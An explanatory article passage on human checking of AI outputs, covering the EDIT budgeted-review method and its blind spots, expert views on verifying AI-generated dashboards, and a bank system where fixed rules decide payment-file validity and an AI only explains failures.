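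With a threshold of 0.3 and a penalty of 0.05 per minute, an output that takes two minutes to check needs a score above 0.4, and one that takes eight minutes needs a score above 0.7. EDIT raises the penalty just enough to keep each batch within budget. After each batch, it raises the threshold if the editor confirmed too many of the outputs and lowers it if she confirmed few. It can also use her decisions to improve the scores.

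Mirrokni and colleagues prove that checking with this method never exceeds the budget for any batch. They also prove that the average share of needless checks, in which the editor changes nothing, stays within a chosen limit plus an allowance that shrinks as the number of batches grows. In their main experiments, with 250 batches, the allowance was 4.4 percentage points.

The proof doesn't limit how many wrong outputs EDIT skips. It holds even if the scores are random, and a system that sent nothing to the editor would meet both conditions. In tests on four sets of questions, EDIT with learned scores missed fewer errors than a language model asked to choose what to check. But Mirrokni and colleagues could count the missed errors only because they had an answer key for the skipped outputs.

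EDIT also treats the editor's decision as correct. If she receives five wrong outputs and notices only three of the errors, EDIT records the other two as needless checks. It may then become more selective, and may learn that outputs like those two are safe. In a check of 200 responses, a human annotator agreed with the answer key 96.5% of the time, but the annotator could see the reference answers, which editors at work usually can't. In a pipeline that summarizes what customers want, *From High Recall to High Utility* (2026) found that statements written by experts didn't always match the source material, and it recommends controls on expert feedback too.

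A company could cover both gaps by planting known errors among the outputs it sends to the editor and having her check a random sample of the skipped ones. If she has time for 1,000 checks, for example, she might use 800 on likely errors and 200 on the random sample. If 4% of the skipped outputs are wrong, the sample will contain about eight errors. With a recall of 0.6, she will notice about five of them. That gives only a rough estimate of the error rate among skipped outputs, but the other 800 checks can't give a fair one because those outputs were chosen for being suspicious.

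### When checking takes over the job

AI can also produce work faster than people can review it. For *The Future of Visualization Dashboards in the Age of Generative AI*, Dhanoa, Dai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts in 14 countries about dashboards, the screens of charts that organizations use to follow their data. Most expected dashboard makers to spend less time building dashboards and more time directing and reviewing the AI's work. Six said that the number of AI-generated designs made checking laborious.

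Seven experts said AI-made charts look convincing but are hard to verify. One had seen a chart that looked correct but listed the months in alphabetical order. Five said AI improved their work or let them attempt more, but didn't necessarily save them time. These are the experts' impressions, and the study didn't measure how long they spent checking or how many errors they missed.

Dhanoa and colleagues suggest linking each displayed number to its data, filters and calculations, and showing what changed after an AI edit. They recommend judging these features by the effort they require and the errors people still miss. Both measures matter because a feature that halves the time per check could still leave more errors undetected if people use the time saved to approve twice as many dashboards.

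### Letting rules decide and AI explain

Fixed rules can make the first decision in some checks, without a person or an AI model. In TDWI's *What Happens When You Let AI Explain a Validation Failure*, the software architect Arun Mishra describes a system in which fixed rules decide whether each payment file passes before a bank sends it. If a file fails, an AI model explains in plain language what the rule checked, what it found and why it matters. The model can't change the result, and the same file always gets the same result.

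The rules can run on every file, so nobody needs to draw a sample. But they catch only the faults that someone wrote them to catch. A payment to the wrong customer could pass if the account number is valid and every field is in the right format.

After a file fails, reviewers still decide whether to override the failure, because some failures are harmless formatting quirks. Mishra reports that reviewers sent fewer unclear cases to technical staff once they had the explanations, but gives no figures. Reviewers may have understood the failures better, or reassuring explanations may have led them to dismiss real problems. Mishra warns that even slightly softer wording could influence whether reviewers pass a case on, and recommends logging the rule's result and the AI's explanation separately. To find out whether the explanations improved reviewers' decisions, the bank would also need experts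 to recheck a random sample of the failures that reviewers had overridden.
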